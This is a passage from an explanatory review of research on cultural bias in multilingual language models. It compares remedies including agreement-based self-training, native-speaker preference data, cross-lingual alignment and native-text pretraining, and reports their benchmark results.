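The sum runs over every pair of answers, and cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. If three Indonesian answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, C is 0.8. If C is 0.6 for the English answers, the method treats Indonesian as the stronger language for that question. It translates the most typical Indonesian answer into English and trains the model to give that translation. The training examples also include the model's critique of one of its weaker answers.

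Answers can agree without being accurate. A model that describes an American wedding every time it answers in English would score highly, and the method would then train it to describe that wedding in Indonesian too.

The final training set had 5,007 cultural examples and 1,668 general ones from Aya. On BLEnD, which covers 16 countries and regions, the average score for questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9. When the researchers picked the target answer at random instead of by agreement, the score reached 55.9, so a little over half the gain came from the agreement step. Scores for general abilities fell slightly, by 0.9 points on a common-sense test and 1.4 on Global MMLU.

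The results were disappointing for people who write in other languages. The average score for questions in local languages rose only from 45.7 to 45.9, and that includes the United Kingdom and the United States, where the local language is English. Without those two countries, the average fell from 40.7 to 40.5. Scores rose by nine points for Spain and five for Mexico, but they fell for nine of the other 12 countries, including Ethiopia, where the score in Amharic dropped from 4.2 to 1.7. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in languages such as Hausa and Assamese to a shortage of examples, since each language made up less than 1 percent of the cultural data. The method mainly trained the model to produce answers in English that it could already produce in other languages.

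### Preferences from native speakers

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, partly by selecting the cultural items in Aya and CIDAR. Existing data had little on social norms and everyday assumptions, so native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 new questions, drawing ideas from online posts about culture shock. Native speakers then rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for cultural fit.

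For each training question, the researchers paired the best-rated answer with the worst, then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The answers in a pair differ in how well they suit the culture, which avoids the problem of the two turkey dinners. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers to 150 separate questions per language, and its grades correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

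| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models need some cultural knowledge before this training can help. Mistral's results fit that explanation, since it started lowest and gained least. Llama's results fit it less well, since it started almost as low in Chinese but gained more than any other model.

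Further training on Japanese text made a much bigger difference than CARE's preference data did. It raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, and adding CARE raised it to 6.01. CARE alone added almost nothing to Mistral's Japanese score, but it added 0.4 points after the same kind of Japanese training.

Llama scored higher in Chinese after training on CARE's native judgments (4.89) than after training on UltraFeedback, a general English preference set translated into the target language (4.16). In Arabic, it improved about as much with either dataset, scoring 3.87 with CARE and 3.88 with UltraFeedback. Using CARE's answers as ordinary instruction data worked less well than preference training on either dataset, and cut Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40.

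Guo and colleagues report no harm to the models' general abilities. The main burden is human labor, since nine people prepared and rated the data and another nine checked a sample of the ratings. The test questions are about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, so the scores don't measure which culture a model defaults to.

### When sharing knowledge erases local answers

Many developers want a model to give the same answer in every language, and that aim can work against all of these remedies. A model may learn a fact from English text and fail to produce it in Greek. Cross-lingual alignment tries to prevent this by making the model's internal state for a Greek sentence resemble its state for the English translation. One version reduces

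L = −log [exp(cos(s, t)) / Σ exp(cos(s, b))]

Here s is the model's middle-layer state for a sentence, and t is the state for its translation. The sum runs over the states b for all the candidate translations in the same training batch. The loss falls as s moves closer to t and away from the states for the other translations.

This helps when the right answer is the same everywhere. The chemical symbol for silver is Ag in any language, but a model trained on little Greek chemistry text might answer Ar, the symbol for argon, because the Greek for silver is *argyros*. It does harm when the answer depends on the country, as with the emergency number, which is 911 in the United States and 112 in Greece.

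The table gives invented numbers for both questions. The lead is the score of the correct Greek-language answer minus the score of its rival. Alignment moves the Greek state halfway to the English one, and for simplicity the scores move halfway too.

| Question | Right answer and rival | Lead in English | Lead in Greek before | Lead in Greek after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for silver | Ag, Ar | +4 | −1 | +1.5 |
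| Emergency number | 112, 911 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

If these are the only two candidates, the same shift raises the probability of Ag in Greek from 27 to 82 percent, which corrects that answer, and lowers the probability of 112 from 73 to 27 percent, which makes that answer wrong.

In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B. They tested four alignment methods in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They measured shared knowledge with Global MMLU and local knowledge with a version of BLEnD that removed phrases such as "in Greece", so that only the language hinted at the country. This version tests defaults better than the original BLEnD.

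On average, all four methods raised the score for shared knowledge and lowered the score for local questions. The method in the formula raised the shared-knowledge score the most, by 2.3 points. Training a model to prefer responses in the language of the question raised it by 1.9 points but lowered the local score by 3.4. Plain training on translated instructions raised the shared-knowledge score by 0.9 points and lowered the local score the least.

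About 40 percent of the local questions included an answer associated with the United States or the United Kingdom. As training went on, the models chose that answer more often, so they were becoming more Western as well as less accurate. But the training examples were translated from English, so their content may have contributed to the shift.

One of the four methods avoids that problem because it involves no training. It steers the model's processing toward English by adding the average difference between its states for English prompts and for their translations. When Han and colleagues applied it to the model trained on translated instructions, the local score fell from 46.9 to 46.5 and the shared score rose from 59.7 to 59.9. This is close to a direct test of whether English-like processing makes answers less local, and the effect was in the expected direction but very small.

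Steering toward the local culture at the same layer raised the local score to 48.1 and lowered the shared one to 59.6. Local steering worked best at layer 28 of 48, and English steering at layer 20. The researchers therefore combined the two, which improved both scores and made the models choose American and British answers up to 4 percentage points less often. The trained models still chose those answers more often than the original model did. Han and colleagues infer that alignment permanently destroys some cultural nuance, but another method might recover what theirs could not.

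### Pretraining on native text

The most expensive remedy is to change a model's pretraining data. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) compared native and translated text in a controlled experiment, training small models from scratch in Indonesian and Tamil. They trained some models only on native text, some only on text machine-translated from English, and some on translated text followed by a smaller amount of native text.

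After further training on the same translated examples, the models pretrained on translations did about as well as the native ones, or better, at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But they did much worse at classifying Indonesian posts as clean, rude or hateful. The table shows accuracy on that task, averaged over the three categories.

| Parameters | No pretraining | Translated text | Translated, then native | Native text |
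|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.3% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| 355 million | 41.8% | 44.1% | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| 774 million | 41.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% | 54.7% |

For the smallest model, pretraining on 2.9 billion tokens of translated text was barely better than no pretraining. Velasco and Roque attribute the gap between the translated and native models to the cultural nuance of the task, which is plausible, since insults rarely translate well. But half of the English source text came from a collection of educational web pages, which probably contain few insults. The native models also had about 50% more text. The third group closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap with a billion native tokens, which is somewhat encouraging for developers who have little native text.

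The closest evidence on whether training on local news or social media instead of Wikipedia reduces Western bias comes from the models tested in CAMeL, and it is weak. Adding tweets to AraBERT's training data made little difference to its Cultural Bias Score. However, the tweets were added to its original text, which included Wikipedia, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer replaced Wikipedia with local sources. Two versions of CAMeLBERT, one trained only on formal Arabic and the other only on dialects, scored 56.8 and 56.5 percent.

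None of these pretraining comparisons isolates the effect of native or local text on cultural defaults. Velasco and Roque varied the training text under fairly controlled conditions but didn't measure defaults, while CAMeL measured defaults in models whose training text hadn't been chosen to test this effect. Running an Indonesian version of CAMeL on Velasco and Roque's paired models would come much closer to isolating the effect and require no new pretraining.
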